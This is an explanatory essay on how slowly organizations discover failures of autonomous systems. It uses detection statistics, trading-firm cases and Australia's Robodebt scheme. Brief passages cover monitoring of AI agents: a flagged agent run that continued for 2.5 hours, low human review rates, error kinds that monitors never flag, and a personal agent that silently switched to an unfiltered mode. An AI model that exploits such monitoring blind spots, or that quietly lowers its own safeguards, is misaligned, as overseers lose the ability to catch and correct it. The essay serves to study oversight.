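# Why organizational oversight of autonomous systems runs behind the systems

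## What is discovery lag, and how can it be measured?

Organizations leave many decisions to autonomous systems, meaning software that takes actions with outside effects without a person approving each one. Examples include a trading firm's program that buys and sells shares faster than anyone can follow, a welfare agency's program that works out who owes money back, a platform's classifier that takes down posts, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using websites) that edits a company's code overnight. The software doesn't have to be intelligent, so a fixed rule in a benefits computer qualifies. A chatbot is not autonomous in this sense if a clerk reads every draft before sending it, because a person is approving each action.

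Discovery lag is the time from a harmful or unintended action by an autonomous system until someone with authority to stop it recognizes the action. If a clerk spots the fault but cannot switch anything off, the lag continues. Oversight is an organization's ability to learn what an autonomous system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly, as deliberate activity by people assigned to monitor a system and intervene. It adds that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. In a large organization, different people often have the understanding and the control, so the lag includes the time it takes for one to inform the other.

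### From action to repair

Six moments mark the course of a failure, and something different can hold up each step.

| Moment | What happens | What can delay the next moment |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The system does something harmful or unintended | No log, alert or complaint line picks up a trace |
| First signal | A trace appears that could reveal the problem, such as an alert, a complaint, a log entry or a loss | Nobody reads it |
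| First person | Someone inside or outside the organization notices | The person cannot reach anyone with authority, or nobody believes them |
| Recognition | Someone who can stop the system accepts that something is wrong | Doubt, cost, or the lack of a working off switch |
| Stop | The harmful activity ends | The organization does not know whom the system harmed |
| Repair | The organization finds everyone affected, undoes the harm and corrects the cause | |

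Escalation is passing a signal from whoever noticed it to someone with authority. The order of noticing, escalating and stopping can vary. A hard limit, a preset bound that blocks or halts the system without a human decision, may stop it before anyone has noticed anything.

Researchers divide this timeline at different points. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, count three lags for AI agents: from the action to an automated monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents, measures mitigation time from the onset of the fault, so it includes detection time. Two organizations can therefore report the same "time to mitigate" but be measuring different intervals.

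One interval can be long even when the others are short. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. Roughly nine-tenths of the total time passed after the person had started investigating, so a company that published only its detection time would have appeared to have excellent oversight.

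Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes delays in detecting failures. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. When one component could not find a file it needed, it switched to an unfiltered mode and logged the change, but the log line went unread for five days. Wu collected 22 such failures, and in each one every automated indicator stayed green for a period of between 13 hours and 60 days. Detection typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. The figures come from one system with one operator, so the ratio may not hold for others.

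Larger samples have to come from outside software. Public health agencies have a target called 7-1-7, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete a set of early response actions within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 events in five countries. Officials met the detection target in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but all three in only 27%. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events in Thailand. Officials there met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but all three in only half.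 That is close to the 52% expected if success at each stage were independent of success at the others.

The weakest stage also depends on the type of problem. In the five-country data, officials took a median of 38 days to detect diseases carried by insects and ticks and 4 days to respond. For food- and waterborne diseases, they took 1 day to detect and 17 to respond. Each group had only five events, so the exact medians are unreliable, but the reversal is clear. For Thailand's most dangerous diseases, officials detected only 71% of events on time, but they notified on time in 95% and responded on time in 99%. Thai law requires officials to report these diseases within three hours and investigate within twelve, but those deadlines apply only once someone knows about the disease.

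The harm a system does is roughly the rate at which it causes harm multiplied by the time until someone stops it. At Knight Capital, a US trading firm, the rate in 2012 was high enough for less than an hour to be ruinous, while a benefits program that wrongs a few dozen people a day needs months or years to do comparable damage. The product is only approximate, because rates change and some harm continues after the stop until it is repaired, as when a family is still without its payment. An hour saved at any stage before the stop is equally useful, so a faster monitor will not help much if the delay is in the meeting where people decide whether to shut the system down.

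### How long a sample takes to find an error

Many organizations rely on people checking a sample of what the system did. Suppose the system makes n decisions a day, reviewers look at a random share s of them, a fraction p of decisions are wrong, and a reviewer who sees a wrong one recognizes it with probability d. Reviewers then catch n·s·p·d errors a day on average, and the expected wait for the first catch is

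1 / (n·s·p·d) days.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 0.5% of them wrong, and reviewers read a 1% sample and recognize 60% of the errors in it. They read 100 decisions a day, which contain 0.5 errors on average, and catch 0.3 errors a day. The first catch therefore comes after 3.3 days on average. But a single error looks like an isolated mistake, and if reviewers need five to see a pattern, the average wait is about 17 days. If less attentive reviewers recognize only one error in ten, the first catch takes 20 days on average and the fifth takes 100.

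If d is again 0.6 but the system errs only once in a million decisions, the expected wait to catch one error is about 46 years. No plausible increase in reviewing staff would shorten that wait enough, so sampling is the wrong way to look for rare errors that would be catastrophic.

These are averages, and actual times vary widely by chance. In the first example, there is a 37% chance that reviewers have caught nothing after 3.3 days, and a 5% chance after ten.

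Multiplying the wait by the number of errors a day (n·p) gives the number of wrong decisions the system has made by the time of the first catch. The volume and the error rate cancel, leaving 1/(s·d). With a 1% sample and a hit rate of 0.6, that is 167 wrong decisions, whether they take three days or 46 years to accumulate. With a hit rate of 0.1, it is 1,000. An organization can therefore work out how many people its system will wrong before anyone notices, even if it doesn't know how often the system errs. It does need to know the hit rate, d, which few organizations do, because measuring it means planting known errors among the cases.

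AI companies review far less than 1% of records. From the companies' own reports, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work records for review, and that people at Anthropic read about 50 records a week out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. If those 50 records a week were drawn at random, the error rate and the better hit rate of the example would give a first catch after nearly seven weeks. In practice, the monitors pick out suspicious records, which raises p among the ones people read, perhaps enormously. But people don't see the kinds of error that the monitors never flag, so for those errors s is zero and the wait has no end.

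### The price of fewer false alarms

The sampling formula treats every caught error as a sign of a fault, but most systems make some errors even when they are working normally. Suppose reviewers of 100 decisions a day ordinarily catch one error every ten days, and a fault raises this to three. Three catches in ten days would then suggest a fault, but even without one, chance produces three or more in about one ten-day period out of twelve. The organization will soon stop listening to someone who calls a halt each time. Any rule for raising alarms trades false alarms, which prompt investigation when nothing is wrong, against delay in detecting real faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) predicts that this balance will become harder to keep as AI systems and their monitors grow.

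Statisticians worked out the terms of this trade for factory inspection. In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score W. After each observation x, the score changes by the logarithm of a ratio: how probable x would be if the system had gone wrong, f₁(x), over how probable it would be if all were well, f₀(x). The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold h:

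W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]), alarm when W ≥ h.

Suspicious observations raise the score and ordinary ones lower it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good behavior would push the score far into the negative, and a new fault would go unnoticed while the score climbed back.

A system at Imperial College London has applied such a test to English hospitals since 2007. It runs CUSUM charts on routine hospital records and sends monthly alerts on deaths across 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models in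 the same way, by scoring each interaction for a property such as reliability or safety and watching the scores for a lasting shift.

How fast can any such test be? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, posed this as a problem of optimal stopping. Let γ be the mean number of observations between false alarms, and let D be the information that each observation carries about the change (formally the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] once the fault has begun). The least achievable delay, taken over the worst case, is then about

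ln(γ) / D observations.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, traces the result to the third theorem of that paper. CUSUM attains the bound, and *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that CUSUM is the best possible rule under Lorden's worst-case criterion at every level of γ, not only in the limit.

The logarithm comes from the threshold, h. While nothing is wrong, the score drifts downward, and the probability that it climbs to h by chance falls exponentially as h rises. Setting h to ln(γ) is therefore enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. Once a fault has begun, the score climbs by D per observation, so the delay grows only linearly with h and is about ln(γ)/D observations at this setting.

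Let D be 0.05. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the formula gives a delay of about 184 observations. With one per 1,000,000, it gives about 276. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, all of them scored automatically, this is the difference between a false alarm every day and one every hundred days, and it costs some 13 minutes of extra delay. (The formula is a leading term that becomes accurate only when false alarms are very rare, so the figures serve better for comparison than for prediction.)

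Lowering the threshold enough to halve the lag of 276 would reduce γ from a million to a thousand, which means a thousand times as many false alarms. Doubling D would also halve the lag, but with no additional false alarms. Better information about what the system is doing is therefore a much better way to shorten the lag than a more sensitive alarm.

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens (word fragments) a language model produces between the start of a made-up passage and the alarm. Each detector was allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. A simple detector that judged each token separately took 31 tokens. Using a better scoring function, still one token at a time, reduced the delay to 18, and a network that also accumulated evidence over time took 11 to 13. Most of the gain came from the better score. Lorden's bound, the lower limit on the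 delay, was about 1.3 tokens for this data, far below what even the best detector achieved. Itkin attributes much of the gap to information in the data that the learned score did not capture.

### What the measurements leave out

Those delays of 11 to 13 tokens cover only the passages that the detector caught, and at that false-alarm budget every detector caught fewer than a third. Including the misses raises the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The same bias affects all data on discovery lag, and there is usually no way to correct it. A failure that nobody has discovered has no discovery date, so the average leaves it out, although its lag may be the longest. Wu calls this surviving-silence bias. The collection of 22 faults includes only those that ended in a completed postmortem.

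*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 36 AI incidents verifiable from court documents, regulatory filings and similar public records. Of these, 53% were silent, meaning that no alert came before an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. Bajaj points out that if none of an organization's measurements can tell the failing system from a healthy one, the expected time to detection is infinite until somebody adds a new measurement or the damage shows up elsewhere. The sample leaves out incidents that never came to light.

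The bias also distorts trends. A fault that began last month can appear in today's data only if someone found it within a month, so recent lags always look short and an organization can seem to be improving when it is not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a method from epidemiology that estimates how long reports usually take to arrive, then scales up recent counts to include those still to come. This corrects for late reports but not for incidents that are never reported, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) warns that databases built on news stories are skewed toward novel and emotive cases.

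The start of a discovery lag is often as hard to date as its end. Outbreak investigators need three definitions of the date of emergence. For a disease always present in a region, it is the day cases pass a preset level above normal; for a disease new to the region, the day the first patient's symptoms began; and for other events, the day the threat first met the criteria for reporting. Software that worsens gradually is also hard to date, and in many cases nobody has tried to determine when the problem began. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings and found no recorded start of harm for 865 of them, so they used the date under which a database listed the incident.

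The date of recognition is the hardest to establish, because an organization may know about a problem long before it admits it. A support team may have had complaints for a year and an engineer may have written a memo, yet the official account may begin on the day the board heard. Where liability or a reporting deadline runs from the date of awareness, the organization has a reason to claim a later date. Outsiders can seldom check; Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies providing or deploying the systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Internal emails and tickets would settle many of these dates, but they mostly become public when a court, a regulator or an inquiry forces their release, which tends to happen only after a failure has done a great deal of harm.

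## How did trading firms find out what their algorithms had done?

Algorithm failures at trading firms are among the best-dated failures of autonomous systems, because the firms' computers record the time of every order and regulators can demand the records after a large loss. Citigroup's London arm stopped an erroneous sale after 14 minutes, and Knight Capital stopped a runaway order router after 45. AXA Rosenberg took three years to tell its clients about a coding error, and Two Sigma took more than four to fix weaknesses that its own staff had identified. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from settlements, in which the three US firms neither admitted nor denied the findings. The accounts are therefore limited to what regulators could establish and the firms were willing to leave uncontested.

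### Losses that staff noticed within minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the router's failure on August 1 of that year in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

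The defect was seven years old. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped it once the original order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if switched on.

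In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a program for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused a yes-or-no flag on each order that had once activated Power Peg. An order flagged "yes" would therefore start the new function on an updated server and Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. Knight installed the update in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

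The first sign of the fault came about an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight could still have found it at almost no cost. Some of the orders on August 1 were for trading before the opening, and from about 8:01 a.m. they caused an internal system to send automatic emails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled." By 9:30, when the market opened, the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

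When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending orders nonstop. The router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while filling 212 customer orders, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC's announcement of the case (2013) also put the number of orders sent at more than 4 million. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

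When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen raised no alerts and did not display limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, and because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, averaged over the 45 minutes. At that rate the account would have passed its limit within the first second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

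The technology team then searched for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a malfunction, but here it made Power Peg respond to the flag on those servers too, so more orders set off the same runaway process. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing a problem they had already noticed. The system was losing $10 million a minute, so disconnecting it before looking for the fault would have greatly reduced the loss.

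Citigroup's London trading arm had better protection on May 2, 2022. Its two British regulators each published a detailed account titled *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. To confirm the size, the trader looked at a single figure, which should have been the number of units multiplied by the index price of about $7,684. Because a price feed was down, the software multiplied by −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

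At this point Citigroup had hard limits, which cancelled an order, and soft blocks, which only displayed a warning. At 8:56 a window listed 711 warnings, 65 of them from hard limits, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. One of them, at the bottom of the list, was about the value of the whole basket, but it contained no number because the price feed was missing. A second window then showed the value of the remaining basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

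The trader may have been used to dismissing warnings. After an earlier, smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader who had closed a similar window said such warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see many false alarms learn to click through them, and the trader in the later incident had no help in finding the warning that mattered among the 711 in one window.

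The automatic controls did much more to contain the error than the warnings did:

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancel orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
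| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | about $25 billion |

The algorithm was also designed to sell slowly, over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Citigroup's system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the orders' arrival. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. As prices fell, that desk called other traders and checked newswires to find out what was moving the market, unaware that Citigroup itself was selling. A separate monitoring team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled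 the order. The team got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the error at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked a related trade correctly. The risk screen showed an $800 million bet on falling share prices, and the figure was growing fast. It should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The trader had taken about ten and a half minutes to notice the error and another three and a half to stop the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate.

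The covering desk's search through the newswires also shows how much harder it can be to explain a market movement than to see one. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon, but regulators took months to publish an explanation.

### Errors that clients paid for

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a computer model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, such as having too much money in a single industry, and another part, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns to choose a portfolio. *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (SEC, 2011) describes an error in the code connecting the optimizer to a new risk component, which the firm introduced in April 2007. Some risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the two programmers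 who connected the component did not convert between them. A 5% risk entered as 0.05, for example, would count for a hundredth of what it should. The optimizer therefore gave far too little weight to risks that many companies share.

For 26 months the model built portfolios with one of its main risk controls effectively switched off. It did not crash or produce obviously absurd portfolios. The firm's simulations before the launch had not revealed the mistake, and nobody independent of the two programmers had checked their code.

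Investment results were a poor guide to the fault, because a modest loss is hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose an error costs a portfolio one percentage point of return a year, and the portfolio's return normally differs from its benchmark by about four points a year (one standard deviation). If years are independent, after T years the error has cost about T points, while chance alone produces a typical deviation of 4√T points. The loss reaches twice that deviation, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

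T = 2 × 4√T, or T = 64 years.

An error that cost five points a year would still take about two and a half years to reach the threshold. Each year's return carries very little information (D in Lorden's formula) about whether the code is wrong, so adjusting the alarm threshold could not have made detection fast.

Clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and were too concentrated in certain industries, the kind of risk that the disabled component should have limited. By early 2009 a team in London had begun testing the model in response. In June 2009 an employee elsewhere in the firm discovered the problem when comparing the existing risk component with a planned replacement produced unexpected results. This was a much better test than looking at returns, because both versions could be run on the same information, so luck in the market could not explain a difference between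 them.

The employee proposed fixing the error immediately. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), the firm's co-founder and chairman, Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and not to fix it until the new version was ready. The employee asked whether to tell the global chief investment officer, and Rosenberg said no. The SEC (2012) later disclosed, when it credited a senior executive for cooperating, that this executive had argued for telling the chief executive. The firm's policy required staff to report any breakdown of risk controls that might cost $100,000 to senior management, and this one cost clients about $217 million.

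Staff followed Rosenberg's instruction for about two months. By August the London team was close to finding the error, and in early September staff who knew about it admitted it. The firm corrected the model for US portfolios later that month and for the others by early November. Some members of the committee that approved the change did not know that it corrected an error. In October, when a director asked about the model's performance, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the error in late November.

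An internal investigation followed. When it ended in mid-March 2010, AXA Rosenberg still had not told clients about the error. At the end of the month the firm disclosed it to SEC examiners, who were already in its offices, and on April 15 it told clients. The error had affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios. In February 2011, almost four years after the mistake and about 15 months after the last correction, the firm announced that it would pay clients about $217 million in compensation.

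Rosenberg, who had the authority to stop the harm, learned of the error in June 2009, ending a discovery lag of about 26 months. The next three to five months were a delay in stopping the harm, and the wait until April 2010 was a delay in repairing it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the discovery lag, because during the later delays the firm already had the information, and the person with the most authority over the model was keeping it from those who might have acted.

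In January 2025, the SEC announced that employees at Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager, had recognized vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019. These vulnerabilities could reduce clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. It repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

In September 2025 US authorities charged a former Two Sigma researcher with secretly manipulating the firm's models. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) dates the alleged manipulation from November 2021 to August 2023. If the allegations are right, Two Sigma had known for at least two years and eight months that its models were vulnerable when the manipulation began, and it continued for another 21 months. The authorities allege that the researcher, motivated by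 pay, made the models appear more valuable than they were, gained $23.5 million and caused clients $165 million of harm (Stempel, *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*, 2025).

According to the charges, one researcher at Two Sigma could secretly alter the models that invested clients' money. In a statement about its own settlement, given to InvestmentNews for *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, the firm emphasized that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients.

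### Why some errors surfaced so much sooner

The four firms lost their time at different stages:

| Firm | Time before anyone noticed | Time from noticing to stopping | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Little after the market opened, but staff had missed 97 earlier emails | Most of 45 minutes | Diagnosing the fault with the router still connected |
| Citigroup | About 10.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | Getting from hundreds of alerts to a person who understood them |
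| AXA Rosenberg | 26 months | 3 to 5 months | Detecting the error, then concealment |
| Two Sigma | Unknown for the weakness; at most about 21 months for the alleged manipulation | At least 4 years and 5 months for the weakness | Acting on what staff already knew |

Knight and Citigroup were losing their own money, and their errors appeared almost at once as positions on screens that staff had every reason to watch. At AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, clients bore the losses, which appeared as somewhat lower returns over months and years. Firms may look harder when the money is theirs, and the concealment at AXA Rosenberg suggests that incentives did matter, but the errors at Knight and Citigroup were also far easier to see. Four cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

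Citigroup noticed one wrong position in ten minutes, but it was slow to discover other problems. In January 2021 its technology staff switched off some duplicate checks in an order router. A software bug also disabled a control against repeated orders, and nobody noticed for about four months. One afternoon in May, the router began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitors raised no alarm because the disabled control should have triggered it. The exchange discovered the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders at 14:45, after the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. At 600 a second, that takes about half an hour, so the router had probably been sending orders for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

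Other gaps in Citigroup's controls lasted even longer. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock after a sharp price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. It did not review the change until after the erroneous sale of May 2022, in which orders went through that the old threshold would have suspended. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its derivatives traders changed limits in a pricing system about 985 times without approval, which they did not know they needed.

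A missing control causes no loss until the day it is needed, so there is no loss for anyone to notice. The defect at Knight likewise caused no loss while it lay dormant from 2005 to 2012, nor did the weaknesses at Two Sigma before someone exploited them. Whether Knight's failure was fast therefore depends on when it is taken to have begun. The harmful trading lasted 45 minutes, but it required a seven-year-old defect, a reused flag and a missed server. Normal accident theory predicts such combinations of small faults in complex systems.

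Both firms had also received warnings about their controls. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test by mistake after the market reopened. The firm changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC later fined it $12 million under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the exchanges. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders in its European business overrode soft warnings, and that erroneous orders might go through as a result. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls.

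The most telling omission was that Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since May 2013. By 2022 that limit was set at $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order. Citigroup did not add a hard limit in London until May 13, 2022, nine years after New York had one and eleven days after the error that cost the firm $48 million.

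The people who discovered the faults at Citigroup and AXA Rosenberg were comparing the system's behavior with a specific expectation. Citigroup's trader knew roughly what the desk's position should be, and AXA Rosenberg's employee had a second version of the risk component. Knight could have made an equally simple comparison, because the orders leaving its router should have matched the orders entering it. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to make this check, and that another part of its software had recorded the customers' orders as complete but had not passed this information to the router.

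The SEC's actions over AXA Rosenberg were its first over errors in a quantitative investment model, although firms had used such models for many years. At least one earlier model probably contained a costly error too. If an error took a fraction of a percentage point from clients' returns each year, and nobody compared the model with another version, the error could have lasted until the firm retired the model without the firm or its clients learning of it.

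## Why did wrong benefit decisions continue for years after people complained?

People who are asked to repay benefits they were entitled to can often tell at once that something is wrong, whereas AXA Rosenberg's clients could not have told a coding error from bad luck by looking at their returns. In Australia and the US state of Michigan, many of these people complained, appealed or went to the newspapers, yet the automated decisions continued for almost two years in Michigan and more than four in Australia. Michigan's agency seems not to have checked how often its software was wrong. Australian officials had evidence against their method before they first used it, and most of the delay came in passing that evidence upward and deciding to stop.

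### How averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office received only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. The scheme later known as Robodebt divided that total evenly into fortnightly amounts and treated these as the person's income.

Suppose a student has no work from July to December and claims a benefit for those 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. In January the student starts a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. The employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the benefit be $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The student had no income while claiming, so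 was entitled to the full $500 and owes nothing. But on an income of $1,000 the benefit would have been only $50, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total. Robodebt also added a 10% "recovery fee," which brings the bill to $6,435.

Averaging income works for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for casual workers and anyone who moved between benefits and work during the year. An expert witness, writing for Austaxpolicy, singled out students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

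A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes how the Department of Human Services worked before the scheme. Compliance officers treated a mismatch with the tax data only as a reason to investigate. Each year they took the roughly 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve overpayments, contacted the person, and if necessary asked the employer for detailed pay records.

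Under Robodebt, the department used the mismatch as the basis for a debt. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of them. Software sent each person a letter. If the person did not reply, or gave an answer the department did not accept, the software averaged their annual income and raised a debt. To disprove the debt, people needed payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some people logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was right, with no warning that the software would then average it. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

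After the full launch in September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

### Five years of warnings

Human Services ran the payments, and a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law governing them. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes what information reached the two departments and how they responded.

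| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may be inconsistent with the law. Human Services finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from the manually calculated amount | Human Services removes averaging from the wording of the proposal that goes to Cabinet |
| May–June 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of people do not respond, so averaging would decide most cases | A written brief for the head of the department goes no further, and the program starts on July 1 |
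| December 2016–January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts, and the main welfare association explains the fault to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme. Human Services adds a manual step but keeps averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | Human Services does not appeal and continues averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm tells Social Services that averaging is not permissible | Social Services pays the bill and leaves the advice in draft |
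| March 2019 | Government solicitors say averaging has no legal basis in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services seeks the opinion of the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The minister announces on November 19 that the department will stop relying on it alone |

The scheme closed altogether on June 30, 2020. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

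Kathryn Campbell headed Human Services until September 2017. The commission concluded that she knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. If so, before the scheme began, a person with great influence over it already understood the main objection, and there was hardly any delay in discovering the problem.

People in the two departments had known about the legal problem since 2014, but others with authority did not know, because officials told them otherwise. Cabinet received a proposal stating that the department's way of assessing income would not change. Officials told the minister who took over in December 2017 that the scheme's legal basis was sound. Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, asked the department's chief lawyer more than once in 2018 whether the program was lawful and was told that it was. A year later Leon gave a similar assurance to the Commonwealth Ombudsman,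 an independent official who investigates complaints about government, and the Ombudsman dropped a section on legality from a report.

Some officials also avoided finding out more, a habit researchers call strategic ignorance. In January 2017, while Campbell was away, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The commission found that Campbell told staff to stop preparing the advice, fearing that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. A few months later, the consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme under a contract with the department. The commission concluded that Campbell decided the department should not receive the report.

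### A ruling for one person at a time

Anyone with a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He told the Department of Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for an appeal.

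It was one of many such rulings. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. Human Services lost the argument in nearly four-fifths of these cases. It dealt with the debts of people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income, on the grounds that the tribunal's members did not all agree.

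The department could do this because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so someone with an identical debt had no way to learn that another person had won. An appeal would have gone to a tier that usually published its decisions. In May 2018 a departmental lawyer recommended against challenging one ruling, partly because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena."

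The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the March 2017 ruling. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said it was impossible to read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. By May 2017, however, she had sent the department's chief lawyer a list of averaging cases that included the ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. The workload was heavy, but it does not explain this failure, which came after somebody had already picked out the ruling as important.

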